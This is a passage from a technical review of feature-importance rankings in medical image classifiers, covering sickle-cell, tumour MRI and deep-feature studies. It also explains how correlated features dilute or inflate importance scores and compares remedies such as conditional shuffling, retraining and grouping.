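The whole ensemble can also be scored without shuffling. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) stacked a random forest and a boosted model to predict house prices and pointed out that the stack has no importance scores of its own, even though both base models do. It set one feature to a series of values in every case, recorded the stack's average prediction at each value and scored the feature by how much that average varied. The method needs no labels, but it can miss a feature that raises predictions for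 half of the cases and lowers them equally for the other half, since the average then stays flat. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* instead calculates how much each base model contributed to a final prediction and then passes that credit back to the features. This requires access to the inside of every model, but it can reveal cases like the network that counted in reverse, which shuffling the input features would not show.

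## What rankings have shown in blood smears, scans and tissue images

The two sickle-cell studies by Petrović and colleagues are useful examples of feature ranking because the group retrained its classifiers on the top features, tested them on new cells and published the counts behind its scores. Readers can use those counts to check what the rankings support.

### From 121 features to fifteen

A specialist at a hospital in Santiago de Cuba labelled 1,663 of the cells as normal, 700 as sickle and 332 as other. Of the 121 features per cell, 41 describe shape, 62 texture and 18 colour.

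Both studies evaluate classifiers with two scores. The F1-score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of cells with a given label that really belong to that class. The SDS-score (for "sickle cell disease diagnosis support") is the share of cells that the classifier correctly sorts into normal and deformed. It falls when a deformed cell is labelled normal, but not when a sickle cell is confused with another kind of deformed cell. According to the 2020 study, the first mistake is more dangerous because a doctor might then withhold treatment from a patient at risk of blocked blood vessels. There were 809 held-out cells, so each cell sorted into the wrong group lowers the SDS-score by 0.12 percentage points.

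In 2020, the group tuned seven kinds of classifier on all 121 features, then ranked the random forest's features by impurity importance. Retraining the forest on the top fifteen raised its SDS-score from 94.56% to 95.05%, a gain of four cells. Gradient boosting on the same fifteen features reached an SDS-score of 95.18% and an F1-score of 93.50%. Fourteen of the fifteen describe shape and one describes texture. The group concluded that colour "has no influence" on the classification.

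### What colour contributes

The 2026 study by Petrović and colleagues tested this more directly by training classifiers on one group of features at a time. The best results were:

| Features | Classifier | F1-score | SDS-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Gradient boosting | 92.75% | 94.31% |
| Texture | Small neural network | 86.49% | 90.48% |
| Colour | Random forest | 77.70% | 82.32% |

Colour is informative in these images, although it ranked last and the study suggests that it may not be relevant to the task. The colour forest found 144 of the 210 sickle cells without any information about their shape. Its SDS-score was also far higher than the 61.7% that a program would get by calling every cell normal, since 499 of the 809 held-out cells are normal.

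The gap between texture and colour is also uncertain. In the study's breakdown of the texture results, the neural network classified 628 cells correctly, fewer than the colour forest's 639. That breakdown gives an SDS-score of 80.1%, but the table reports 90.48%, so one of them must contain an error. The breakdowns for shape and colour match their SDS-scores.

The evidence suggests that colour adds nothing to shape and texture. A stack of two random forests, one trained on shape and the other on texture, had an SDS-score of 95.18%. Adding a third classifier trained on colour lowered it to 94.81%, a difference of three cells. With voting instead of stacking, the best ensembles with and without colour had the same SDS-score, 94.07%.

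Colour may still be informative, even though these ensembles did not need it. This matters to anyone using such a ranking to predict how a classifier will behave, because a model trained on all 121 features can still use colour where shape would have worked as well. The single decision tree in the 2020 study had two colour features among its top twenty, so its predictions could change if a laboratory changed its stain.

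The 2026 study also gives a practical reason for leaving colour out: microscope settings change the colours in a photograph. This is a better argument than the claim that colour is irrelevant, but the study did not test it, which would require running ensembles with and without colour on images from another microscope.

### The stacked ensemble's list

The best ensemble of the 2026 study stacks a random forest trained on the 41 shape features and an extra-trees classifier trained on the 62 texture features. From these two models, the study drew up a list of 20 shape features and 13 texture features that it considers the most important. They can be grouped by what they measure:

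| What they measure | Features |
|---|---|
| Length relative to width | Elongation, aspect ratio, shape factor |
| Closeness to a circle | Circularity, shape, roundness, compactness, sphericity, modification ratio, R factor |
| Size | Major axis, minor axis, largest and smallest Feret diameter, radius of the smallest enclosing circle |
| Layout of the area and outline | Hu moments 1, 2, 3 and 7, first Fourier descriptor |
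| Differences between nearby pixels | Eight versions of contrast, three of dissimilarity |
| Distribution of grey levels | Skewness, kurtosis |

A Feret diameter is the distance between two parallel lines that touch the cell on opposite sides. Hu moments summarise how a cell's pixels are spread around its centre, and they do not change when the cell is rotated. Dissimilarity is calculated like contrast, but without squaring the grey-level differences. The sixteen-pixel patch with a contrast of 2.67 has a dissimilarity of 16/12, or about 1.33.

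Many of the 33 features in the list overlap. Eleven of the thirteen texture features measure how much nearby pixels differ, at various distances and angles, and several of the shape features are different forms of the same measurement. Broadly, the two models depended mostly on how long, how round and how large a cell is, and on how uneven its surface looks. This makes medical sense, since specialists also recognise sickle cells by their shape. The 2020 study's literature review describes an automatic classifier from 1994 that needed only one of its 42 features, circularity, to sort red cells into the same three classes. It agreed with an expert on 92% of the sickle cells.

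Retraining on the 33 features did not reduce accuracy. The stack of a random forest and extra trees had an F1-score of 93.35% and an SDS-score of 95.30% with either all 103 features or the selected 33. A stack of two random forests improved slightly, with its F1-score rising from 93.14% to 93.47% and its SDS-score from 95.18% to 95.30%. Measuring a cell took 1.19 seconds on average instead of 1.68, which for a thousand cells is about 20 minutes instead of 28. Training took 10.31 seconds with the selected features and 9.05 seconds with all of them, although the two ensembles timed were not quite the same. These training times don't support the paper's claim that its analysis contributes to shorter training.

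The new ensemble barely improves on the 2020 models on these cells. Its SDS-score is better than the earlier gradient boosting classifier's by a single cell, and its F1-score is slightly lower. The group had also tried dozens of combinations and picked the best by their scores on the same 809 cells, which favours combinations that scored well by chance.

### The test on new cells

In a stricter test, the group ran three models on 1,440 new cells, which experts had labelled as normal (1,099), sickle (192) or other (149).

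| Result on the new cells | Random forest (2020) | Gradient boosting (2020) | Stacked ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1-score | 86.20% | 87.32% | 90.71% |
| SDS-score | 89.72% | 89.51% | 93.33% |
| Normal cells called deformed | 57 | 64 | 30 |
| Sickle cells called normal | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Other deformed cells called normal | 75 | 72 | 66 |

All three models did worse than on the original held-out cells, but the stack's performance fell the least. It classified no sickle cells as normal and raised about half as many false alarms as the earlier models. However, it correctly classified only 76 of the 149 cells with other deformities. Some of the apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. The study shows cells that the experts had labelled normal, but its authors now think the classifier was right to label them sickle.

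This is good evidence that the stack generalises better than the 2020 models, but weaker evidence about the ranking, because the study does not report whether the stack used the selected features or all 103 shape and texture features in this test. The improvement is also hard to attribute to dropping colour, since the best versions of the 2020 models had already dropped it.

### Does the list explain the stack?

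The paper concludes that its ranking sheds light "on the functioning of opaque models". The ranking partly explains how the two base models work, but it explains much less about the stack as a whole.

The study describes its scores only as importance scores from tree-based methods. They are probably impurity importance, which the group used in 2020 and which its software computes for both forests and extra trees. Each base model ranked only its own features, so the list cannot show whether elongation matters more to the final decision than skewness. The list also omits the scores, so a reader can't tell whether the first feature is slightly or much more important than the twentieth.

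How much the texture features matter depends on how the combining model uses the texture classifier, which the study does not report. A rough comparison suggests that texture improved the results only a little. The best classifier trained on shape alone confused normal and deformed cells in 46 held-out cases, and the stack did so in 38. The stack could still depend heavily on texture, because it may use texture to classify many cells that it could have classified by shape.

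Measuring permutation importance for the whole stack would settle the matter. The stack classifies all 1,440 new cells in 0.05 seconds, so shuffling each of the 103 features five times would require 515 passes and take about 26 seconds. The cells are suitable for this test because neither layer of the stack trained on them. Until someone runs it, the list is best read as a description of two base models and as a successful feature selection.

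### Three rankings of tumours

Studies of tumours in MRI scans use the same kinds of ranking, usually with more features and fewer patients. *Texture Feature Analysis for Classification of Early-Stage Prostate Cancer in mpMRI* (Muftah, Shermer and Langbein, 2024) classifies regions of the prostate as suspicious or normal. *An Explainable Radiomics-Based Classification Model for Sarcoma Diagnosis* (Correra, Gunnarsson and colleagues, 2025) separates sarcomas, which are cancers of bone and soft tissue, from healthy tissue in the same patients. *Machine learning vs. radiomics for discriminating atypical cartilaginous tumors from benign enchondromas* (Joham, Woltsche and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harmless cartilage tumours from a kind that can become more aggressive.

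| Study | Importance score | Data behind the score | Top of the ranking | Check on stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muftah and colleagues | SHAP values | Two datasets, separately and combined; training or test cases not specified | Simple intensity statistics, then co-occurrence texture | Compared the datasets |
| Correra and colleagues | Impurity importance | The 303 samples used to train the final forest | Mean and median intensity after wavelet filtering | None |
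| Joham and colleagues | Half boosting gain, half difference between the tumour types | Gain from 100 models, each trained on a random 80% of the cases | Texture after wavelet filtering | Tested accuracy on altered images, but not the ranking |

The prostate and sarcoma rankings seem to conflict on how many features a classifier needs. Muftah and colleagues measured intensity and texture in three types of MRI image and found that about 14 features almost entirely determined the forest's output. On the larger dataset, eight of the 14 were simple statistics such as the mean, spread and skewness of the intensities. Local binary patterns, which record whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours, had almost no effect. The study removed many features before training, which could by itself explain the short list, but most features also had negligible SHAP values in a forest trained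 on all of them.

In the sarcoma study, by contrast, 849 of the 851 features had an importance above zero. The highest score was 0.025, and the top ten features accounted for only 13% of the total. Correra and colleagues argue that robust performance on their varied scans required nearly all of the features.

The choice of score is a more likely explanation, since a feature's impurity importance rises even when a split only fits noise. The sarcoma forest's 200 trees had no depth limit, so they could keep splitting a group until one sample was left and would use almost any feature in some split. Retraining on the top 20 or 50 features, as in the sickle-cell study, would have shown whether the other 800 were needed.

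The sarcoma ranking also explains a fairly weak classifier, which got 42 of 58 held-out samples right. Most of the top features come from filtered images, so even a specialist would struggle to picture them. The top-ranked feature is the mean intensity after a wavelet filter that keeps fine detail in one direction and smooths the other two. Correra and colleagues say the ranking supports the "biological plausibility" of the predictions because sarcomas have complex textures. That claim is too strong, because almost any ranking dominated by texture features would fit that explanation.

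### When the ranking reflects the labels

In the cartilage study, Joham and colleagues trained 100 boosted models, which together used 69 of 1,409 features. They ranked the features with their own score, which averaged each feature's rank by average gain and its rank by how strongly it differed between the two tumour types.

Only the rank by gain concerns the classifier. If one feature ranks 1st by gain and 40th by difference, and another ranks 15th on both, their average ranks are 20.5 and 15. The second feature finishes higher even though the models relied much more on the first. Combining the ranks is a reasonable way to find features that might interest a radiologist, but it explains the models poorly, because a feature can rank high largely because of a difference that they barely used.

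The meaning of the top features is also in doubt because of how the tumours were labelled. The study had no tissue diagnoses. A tumour counted as the more aggressive type if it met any one of several criteria on the scan, including a size above 4.9 cm. The aggressive tumours averaged 5.4 cm and the harmless ones 1.4 cm, which would be a more than fiftyfold difference in volume if their shapes were similar.

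Some of the top features increase with tumour size. Total energy, which ranked seventh and eighth in two versions, adds up the squared intensities over the whole tumour, so a larger tumour has more of it even if its tissue is identical. Large area emphasis, another prominent feature, is high when a tumour contains large zones of uniform intensity, and a 14 mm tumour has little room for them. Joham and colleagues interpret these features as signs of changes in the cartilage, such as a higher water content. That may be right, but the classifier could also have learned to estimate size and so reproduce part of the labelling rule. Comparing tumours of similar size would help to distinguish the two explanations, although 23 aggressive tumours may be too few for this.

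The ranking would look equally convincing whether or not a highly ranked feature encodes the labelling rule, because a feature that does will have a high gain, a large difference between the groups and a tiny p-value.

### How far the rankings agree

Of the three tumour studies, only the prostate study repeated its analysis on a second group of patients. It trained forests with the same settings separately on a public dataset of 265 samples and on 90 samples from its own clinic. Intensity statistics and co-occurrence texture mattered in both datasets and local binary patterns mattered in neither, so the results agreed well on families of features. They agreed only partly on single features, because the individual texture features and the size of their effects differed.

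Joham and colleagues checked robustness by adding noise to the test images and rotating them by up to 15 degrees. Accuracy hardly changed (p = 0.90 for the difference). This shows that the predictions are robust to small changes in the image, but the order of the features could still vary from one trained model to the next. The researchers could have measured that variation across their 100 trained models, but they reported only the average.

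Studies can also average importance scores across different kinds of model. *Robust Multicenter CT Radiogenomics for Dual EGFR and KRAS Prediction* (2026), which predicts gene mutations from lung scans, averaged SHAP values over cross-validation folds and five model configurations. The top-ranked feature was a measure of shape, the share of a box around the tumour that the tumour fills. This average is less likely to reflect the quirks of one model, but it describes none of the five exactly. A feature that is vital to one configuration and useless to the other four could rank in the middle.

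### Features without a readable name

The rankings discussed so far consist of measured features, and even the obscure ones have a formula that a reader can look up. Many newer systems add deep features, which have no such formula.

A high rank means that the predictions depend on the feature, whether it is a deep feature or a measurement such as circularity. A developer can use a deep feature's rank to shrink the model or look for faults, but a clinician learns very little from it, because "output 412 of the network" does not correspond to anything visible in the image.

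Ullah, De Falco and Sannino (2026), in *Explainable Multi-Modal Medical Image Analysis*, tried to make deep features more interpretable by summarising them. Their system passes an image through the neural network MobileNetV2 and reduces 1,280 of its outputs to 26 statistics, including the mean, skewness and entropy. It also measures texture, edges, colour and shape directly. They then ranked the groups of features by how accurately a decision tree could classify images using each group alone.

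On breast ultrasound images, the 26 statistics came first, with 80.80% accuracy, and the best group of measured features reached 74.58%. The paper attributes this to "straightforward intensity-based descriptors" and to differences in grey-level texture between benign and malignant lesions. However, the statistics summarise the network's outputs, not the pixels, so they describe the image even less directly than the outputs do. The mean, for instance, is the average of 1,280 outputs, each of which responds to a pattern the network has learned. If one image strongly activates output 7 and another activates output 900 equally strongly, their means can be identical even though the network has detected different patterns.

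For brain scans, removing the weakest feature groups one by one eliminated all the deep features and raised accuracy to 99.44%. The two remaining groups were measured features that describe texture and spatial frequency. The accuracy may be inflated, because the dataset's creators made its 2,400 images by altering copies of just 23 scans, about 100 images per scan. The paper does not mention whether all copies of a scan stayed on the same side of the training-test split. If they didn't, the test images were near-duplicates of training images, and the top features may be those that best identify a particular scan.

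The explanations of single predictions also had problems. The study used LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one case. For one brain image, the classifier gave a 97% probability of a malignant tumour, but the simple model gave only 44%. Because the simple model favoured the opposite diagnosis, its explanation of the classifier's prediction is hard to trust.

One peer reviewer told Ullah and colleagues that ranking features was only a basic, "Level 0" form of explanation. In response, they added descriptions that link each kind of feature to something a radiologist might see, such as a rough boundary. These descriptions make the output easier to read, but they did not test whether the descriptions were true of the images. The other reviewer suggested checking the results over repeated runs, and in the published paper Ullah and colleagues left repeated random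 splits to future work.

Another approach is to look for measured features that correlate with the deep ones. *Rad-VLSM* (2026), which presents a system for outlining and diagnosing tumours, found correlations of up to about 0.52 between its most useful deep features and its top-ranked measured features. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the deep feature. Some measured features are also hard to interpret, such as the paper's example, the grey-level non-uniformity of pixel runs in a filtered image.

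Other systems that mix deep and measured features rank only the measured ones. *AI-Enhanced Virtual Biopsies for Brain Tumor Diagnosis in Low Resource Settings* (2025) trains a random forest on 1,280 deep features and eight measured ones, and charts the importance of the eight. With the usual setting for a random forest, each split considers about 36 randomly chosen features, so only about one split in five could use a measured feature. The chart can show which of the eight ranked highest, but all eight might be nearly irrelevant to the forest's predictions.

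Two studies of kidney tumours have a milder version of this problem. *Complementary Roles of Radiomics and Foundation Representations in Renal Cell Carcinoma Classification* (2026) and *Radiomics–Foundation Fusion for Interpretable RCC Classification* (2026) both computed permutation importance for the measured features from the complete model's performance. This method is sound, and the results show that the models used measured texture. But neither ranking includes the deep features, so a reader cannot tell whether texture supplied most of the model's accuracy or a small part of it.

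Shuffling all the deep features together would provide the missing measure of how much the model depends on them. Each patient would receive another patient's complete set of network outputs but keep their own measured features. A sharp fall in accuracy would mean that the model depends mainly on numbers nobody can interpret, so the ranking of the measured features would matter much less. If accuracy barely fell, that ranking would cover most of what the model uses.

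## How correlated features distort a ranking, and what can be done

Features measured from the same image are often correlated because their formulas use the same few quantities, such as area, perimeter and length. A ranking scores each feature separately, which can lead to two opposite errors, dilution and inflation. In dilution, several features carry the same information, and each can look unimportant because the others make up for its loss. In inflation, a feature scores too high because it is correlated with another one.

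### Duplicates in the sickle-cell list

The 20 shape features that Petrović and colleagues listed as most important in 2026 include three pairs of duplicates. The formulas come from the 2020 study by Petrović and colleagues:

| Feature | Duplicate | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Circularity = 4π × area / perimeter² | Shape = perimeter² / area | Shape = 4π / circularity |
| Roundness = 4 × area / (π × major axis²) | Compactness = √(4 × area / π) / major axis | Compactness = √roundness |
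| Elongation = largest / smallest Feret diameter | Shape factor = smallest / largest Feret diameter | Shape factor = 1 / elongation |

A decision tree only compares a feature with a threshold, so it can make the same split with either member of a pair. Requiring a circularity above 0.8 is the same as requiring a shape value below 15.7, since 4π / 0.8 ≈ 15.7. The two splits can differ slightly on new cells, because software usually puts the threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values. If those values are circularities of 0.78 and 0.82, the threshold is 0.8. The corresponding shape values are 16.11 and 15.32, and their midpoint is equivalent to a circularity of 0.7995. Only a new cell with a circularity between 0.7995 and 0.8 would go down a different branch.

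The list therefore contains at most 17 distinct measurements. The 2020 ranking had two of the same pairs among its top fifteen features. The 2026 study lists shape factor as one of three additions to the earlier list, but shape factor is the reciprocal of elongation, which was already there.

The overlap goes well beyond exact duplicates. The area of an ellipse is π × major axis × minor axis / 4. Substituting this into the formula for roundness gives minor axis / major axis, the reciprocal of the aspect ratio. If every cell were a perfect ellipse, ten of the 20 features would depend on the aspect ratio alone: aspect ratio itself, the six features in the table, sphericity, modification ratio and R factor. They carry different information only because real cells have dents, points and ragged edges. Their number partly reflects how many formulas the researchers chose to compute, so they are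 not ten independent pieces of evidence that a cell's length relative to its width matters.

### How duplicates dilute a score

Suppose an outcome is equal to a feature x, and a linear model has to predict it from three identical copies of x. Any weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions. A small penalty on large weights, which is common in practice, makes the weights equal, so the model averages the copies:

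prediction = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) / 3

Shuffling one copy now moves the prediction only a third as far as shuffling a single x with a weight of 1 would, so the squared error rises by only (1/3)² = 1/9 as much. With m copies, each scores 1/m² of the undivided score, so each of ten copies would score 0.01 of it.

The same result follows from a theorem by Hooker and Mentch. They proved that for a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling feature j increases the total squared error by an expected

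2 × βⱼ² × Σ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

where βⱼ is the feature's weight and the sum adds up the squared distances of its values from their mean. The correlations between features do not appear in the formula. They matter only through the weights, and here the copies have cut the weight from 1 to 1/3.

Other scores fall by different amounts. A tree can split on any of the copies with the same result, so if a forest picks among them at random, each gets a third of the impurity credit on average. SHAP values also give each copy a third, because the copies play identical roles. Dropping one copy and retraining the model does not reduce performance, since the other two contain the same information, so the copy's score under this method is 0. Shuffling all three copies into the same new order restores the full score of 1. If each copy is shuffled separately, their errors partly cancel in the average, and the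 group scores only 2/3.

The outcome is now x + 0.6z, where z is a new feature that is independent of x and has the same spread. The property that x measures accounts for 74% of the variation in the outcome, and z accounts for 26%. Each row of the table is scaled so that x would score 1 if the model had only one copy of it.

| Score | Each copy of x | z |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.11 | 0.36 |
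| Impurity importance, on average | 0.33 | about 0.36 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Drop and retrain | 0 | 0.36 |
| Shuffling all copies of x together | 1 for the group | 0.36 |

The weaker feature overtakes all three copies on every score that treats them separately. It falls behind only in the last row.

This effect may be smaller for impurity importance in a real forest. The 2020 sickle-cell forest chose each split from 11 features drawn at random out of 121. A single feature is available at about 9% of splits, at least one of three copies at 25%, and at least one of the ten length-to-width features at 63%. Trees therefore have more chances to split on a property that has many versions, and the combined importance of those versions can be higher than a single feature would have had.

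### A classifier in which nothing seems to matter

The scikit-learn example *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* shows how severe dilution can be in medical data. It uses the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, where the task is to tell malignant tumours from benign ones using measurements of their cell nuclei. Many of these features overlap. For instance, radius, perimeter and area all measure the size of a nucleus.

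A random forest of 100 trees classified about 97% of the held-out cases correctly. Calling every tumour benign would be correct for about 63%, so the forest must have learned a good deal from the features. Yet anyone who saw only the feature ranking would conclude that no feature mattered. Shuffling any one feature's values lowered accuracy on the training cases by at most 0.012, or about five cases out of 426, and the changes on the held-out cases looked like chance.

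The same forest's impurity scores are more believable. According to the scikit-learn documentation, they are fairly trustworthy here because the forest did not overfit and every feature has many possible values. But the credit for nuclear size is still spread over several columns. When a model is accurate and even its highest permutation score is tiny, the likely reason is dilution among correlated features.

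### How shuffling can inflate a score

Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the opposite error with simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise:

| Feature | x₁ to x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ | x₉ | x₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Hooker and Mentch generated 50 datasets of 2,000 cases each. The values of every feature were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the features were independent except for x₁ and x₂, which had a correlation of 0.9. They trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model on each dataset, and ranked the features by permutation importance.

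The first five features have the same weight, so they should tie. When x₁ and x₂ were also independent, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. When x₁ and x₂ were correlated, the linear models kept the correct order, but the forests and neural networks placed x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, which has a larger weight.

The trouble comes from the cases that shuffling creates. In the training data, x₁ and x₂ are nearly always both low or both high, but shuffling one of them produces many cases with one low and one high value. Hooker and Mentch compare this with shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that includes men. Among blood cells, shuffling could produce a cell with a circularity of 0.95 and a shape value of 19, although that shape value corresponds to a circularity of 0.66.

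No training case resembles these new ones, so the model has to extrapolate. A linear model applies the same weights to them. A tree assigns each impossible case to one of its leaves and predicts the average of the training cases there, which may be quite different from it.

In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended only on x₁, while x₂ was correlated with x₁ but had no effect. A forest still splits on x₂ in places, because x₂ is a good substitute when x₁ is not among the candidate features. If both features are 0.1 in some case and shuffling changes x₂ to 0.9, the true outcome is still about 0.1. Trees that rely on x₁ still predict about 0.1, but trees that rely on x₂ group the case with those where both features are high and predict about 0.9. If 30 trees out of 100 do this, the forest's prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.34. This error counts as importance for x₂, even though x₂ has no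 effect on the outcome.

When both features have an effect, correlation also raises their importance scores. A split on x₁ also separates high values of x₂ from low ones, so it reduces the error more than a split on an independent feature with the same weight. With a correlation of 0.9, the sum x₁ + x₂ has almost twice the variance it would have without correlation, so the forest makes more splits on the pair.

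Hooker and Mentch also varied the correlation and the number of cases, this time giving x₁ and x₂ a weight of 0.8. In small datasets, even modest correlations made these two features look more important than features with a weight of 1, particularly in the out-of-bag version of the score. More data removed the effect for weak correlations and reduced it for strong ones. Many radiomics studies have only a few hundred patients and strongly correlated features, the conditions under which this error is most likely.

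Other researchers had already noticed the pattern. According to Hooker and Mentch, Nicodemus and colleagues found in a large 2010 simulation study that out-of-bag permutation scores overestimate the importance of correlated features, and Toloşi and Lengauer reported in 2011 that correlation makes feature rankings unreliable. Hooker and Mentch's main contribution is to explain the pattern by extrapolation.

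### When to expect each error

Dilution depends on how easily the model's other inputs can replace the shuffled feature. Each close substitute increases it, especially in models that rely on several of them, as random forests tend to. Measuring importance by accuracy makes dilution worse, because a small shift in the predicted probability often leaves the predicted class unchanged.

Inflation depends on what the model predicts for combinations of values absent from its training data. Hooker and Mentch argue that inflation requires both a flexible model and correlated features. Their simulation had only one correlated pair, and both features in the pair had strong effects. The Wisconsin data have clusters of overlapping features, so losing one feature does little harm even if the shuffled cases are unrealistic.

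Both errors can affect the same ranking. In the sickle-cell data, shuffling one of the ten length-to-width features may barely change the predictions, while a texture feature closely correlated with only one other may score too high. The correlation between two features therefore does not show whether their scores are too low or too high. A better test is to shuffle the correlated features together and check whether their joint score is much larger than any of their individual scores.

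The remedies differ in how much extra training they need and in how they treat a feature that has an exact duplicate:

| Remedy | Extra models for 121 features | Score of a feature with an exact duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional shuffling | 121 models, each predicting one feature from the rest | About 0 |
| Drop and retrain | 121 classifiers | About 0 |
| Shuffle and retrain | 121 classifiers per round of shuffling | About 0 |
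| One feature per cluster | 1 classifier | Undivided if kept, none if removed |
| Redundancy-reduced SHAP | 1 classifier per round of removal | Undivided if kept, none if removed |
| Shuffling whole groups | None | Shared with its duplicate |

### Conditional shuffling

Conditional shuffling changes only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. It builds each new value as

new value = value predicted from the other features + shuffled residual

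where the residual is the difference between a cell's true value and its predicted value. Suppose a model predicts circularities of 0.70 and 0.90 for two cells whose true values are 0.72 and 0.89. The residuals are +0.02 and −0.01, and swapping them gives new circularities of 0.69 and 0.92. Both fit the cells' other measurements. Ordinary shuffling could give the first cell 0.89 and the second 0.72, which would contradict them.

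In 2008, Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests that uses the forest's own thresholds to divide the cases into regions and shuffles a feature only within each region. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) develops the residual method for any kind of classifier. It also attaches a p-value to each score, so a user can test whether a feature has any importance.

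They tested it on simulated datasets of 300 cases and 100 features, in ten blocks of ten. Features in the same block were correlated, and only five of the 100 had any effect on the outcome. With ordinary shuffling, the share of useless features that passed the significance test rose above the intended 5% as the correlations became stronger, while with conditional shuffling it stayed at 5%. But the two methods were almost equally good at ranking useful features above useless ones. The experiment is good evidence that conditional shuffling helps to decide which features matter at all, but it gives little reason to expect a better ranking.

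Chamma and colleagues also explain why a larger test set does not prevent these false positives. A linear model usually gives a useless feature a small weight by chance, and its other weights are slightly wrong too. If the useless feature is correlated with the others, these errors combine into a part of its score that is fixed once training ends. Testing on more cases measures that part more precisely but does not average it out.

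The drawback of conditional shuffling is that it marks down every feature that the others can predict. Hooker and Mentch's second theorem gives the size of this effect. For a linear model, the conditional score is

2 × βⱼ² × Σ var(xⱼ given the other features)

which replaces the feature's whole variation with the part that the other features leave unexplained. At a correlation of 0.9, only about a fifth remains. In their ten-feature simulation, x₁ and x₂ would therefore score about 0.2 on a scale where x₃ scores 1. The independent feature x₇ would score 0.25 and overtake them, although its weight is only half as large. With exact duplicates there is no residual to shuffle, so circularity and shape would both score 0.

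Such a score helps a researcher decide whether a measurement is worth taking in addition to the others. It is less useful to a haematologist who wants to know what the model relies on, because the model may depend heavily on roundness even if every measure of roundness scores zero.

The method also needs to predict each feature accurately from the rest. If the prediction is poor, the residuals still contain information from the other features, and the result gets closer to that of ordinary shuffling. Chamma and colleagues train the predicting model on the test cases, which is reasonable with several hundred cells but difficult with a few dozen patients.

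### Retraining without the feature

Another way to avoid impossible cases is to remove a feature, train a new model without it and compare the two:

importance of j = error of the model trained without j − error of the original model

Both models make predictions only for real cases. But every feature needs its own retrained model, and the computing time depends on how thoroughly each one is tuned. Petrović and colleagues (2020) took 11 minutes to search for good random forest settings and 132 minutes for gradient boosting. Repeating the search for each of the 121 features would take about 22 hours for the forest and 11 days for gradient boosting. Reusing the original settings is much faster, but those settings may not suit the smaller set of features.

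A variant keeps the column but shuffles it in the training data before training the new model. The new model can learn that the column is useless, and is then tested on intact cases. Hooker and Mentch prefer this to dropping the column because the original and new models have the same number of inputs, which makes them easier to compare statistically. The result depends on the random shuffle, though, so a careful user would repeat the shuffle and train a new model each time.

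In the ten-feature simulation, both kinds of retraining ranked the features in the same order as conditional shuffling, apart from random variation. By the second theorem, retraining has nearly the same formula as conditional shuffling for linear models, so it also understates the importance of features that have substitutes.

The choice of importance measure also affects rankings on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance but low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. They point out that someone using the first ranking to select features might have chosen temperature instead of year, which could have harmed later analysis.

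Retraining measures how well a new model performs without a feature, which can differ greatly from how much the existing model uses it. A sickle-cell forest may split on circularity hundreds of times, yet circularity would score about zero because a new forest could split on another measure of shape instead. If a software update made the laboratory compute circularity wrongly, the existing forest would misclassify cells. A low score after retraining therefore does not show that errors in a feature are harmless for a classifier already in use.

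### Keeping one feature from each cluster

Removing the duplicates before training avoids most of the problem. In the Wisconsin example, scikit-learn calculated the rank correlation between every pair of features. Rank correlation compares how two features order the cases, rather than their values. It then turned each correlation r into a distance, 1 − |r|, and grouped features that were close together. Finally, it kept one feature from each group and trained a new forest, which was still about 97% accurate.

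Rank correlation works well for the sickle-cell duplicates. Taking a reciprocal reverses the order of the cells, and taking a square root preserves it, so each pair has a correlation of exactly −1 or +1 and a distance of 0. Both features in a pair would always end up in the same cluster.

For less extreme correlations, the user has to decide how similar two features must be to share a cluster. The scikit-learn example sets this threshold by eye and keeps the first feature in each cluster. The method needs only one new classifier, but the ranking then describes that classifier and not the original. The feature names in the ranking are also partly arbitrary. If "circularity" represents a cluster of ten features and ranks first, the ranking supports a claim about the cluster, and choosing "roundness" to represent the cluster would have put that name at the top instead.

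*ReSHAPe* (Perniciano, Cau and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of filter with SHAP values. The method treats two features as redundant if their rank correlation is at least 0.7 in either direction. From each redundant group, it keeps the feature whose values are distributed most symmetrically, because a few extreme values can make a model unstable. It then trains a classifier, removes the feature with the lowest mean absolute SHAP value, and repeats both steps until 25 features remain.

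They started with 285 measured features in three sets of images. The correlation filter reduced these to 69 for breast ultrasound, 55 for chest X-rays and 70 for blood cells. The table gives the F1-scores of random forests trained on different selections:

| Images | All 285 features | 25 chosen by SHAP alone | 25 chosen after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.906 |
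| Chest X-rays | 0.958 | 0.956 | 0.963 |
| Blood cells | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.880 |

The filter also cut the time SHAP selection took for the blood-cell forest from almost 50 hours to less than nine. But on blood cells, all five kinds of classifier were slightly less accurate with the filter than with SHAP alone. Perniciano and colleagues suggest that the filter removed partly redundant features that still helped to distinguish similar cell types. This is plausible, since two features with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of the variation in their ranks.

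They also tried keeping the feature in each group that was most informative about the class, instead of the most symmetrical one. This did not improve accuracy consistently, and the blood-cell forest scored 0.874 with either rule. A different feature could therefore represent a group with almost no loss of accuracy. The study presents its 25 features as an interpretable set, but many of them are best read as one of several features that could represent the same property of the image.

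### Shuffling whole groups

Group shuffling doesn't change the feature set or the trained model. It gives each case all of the group's values from one other case, as in the test suggested earlier for deep features. The values within the group therefore stay consistent with one another, and no feature in the group can make up for the loss of another.

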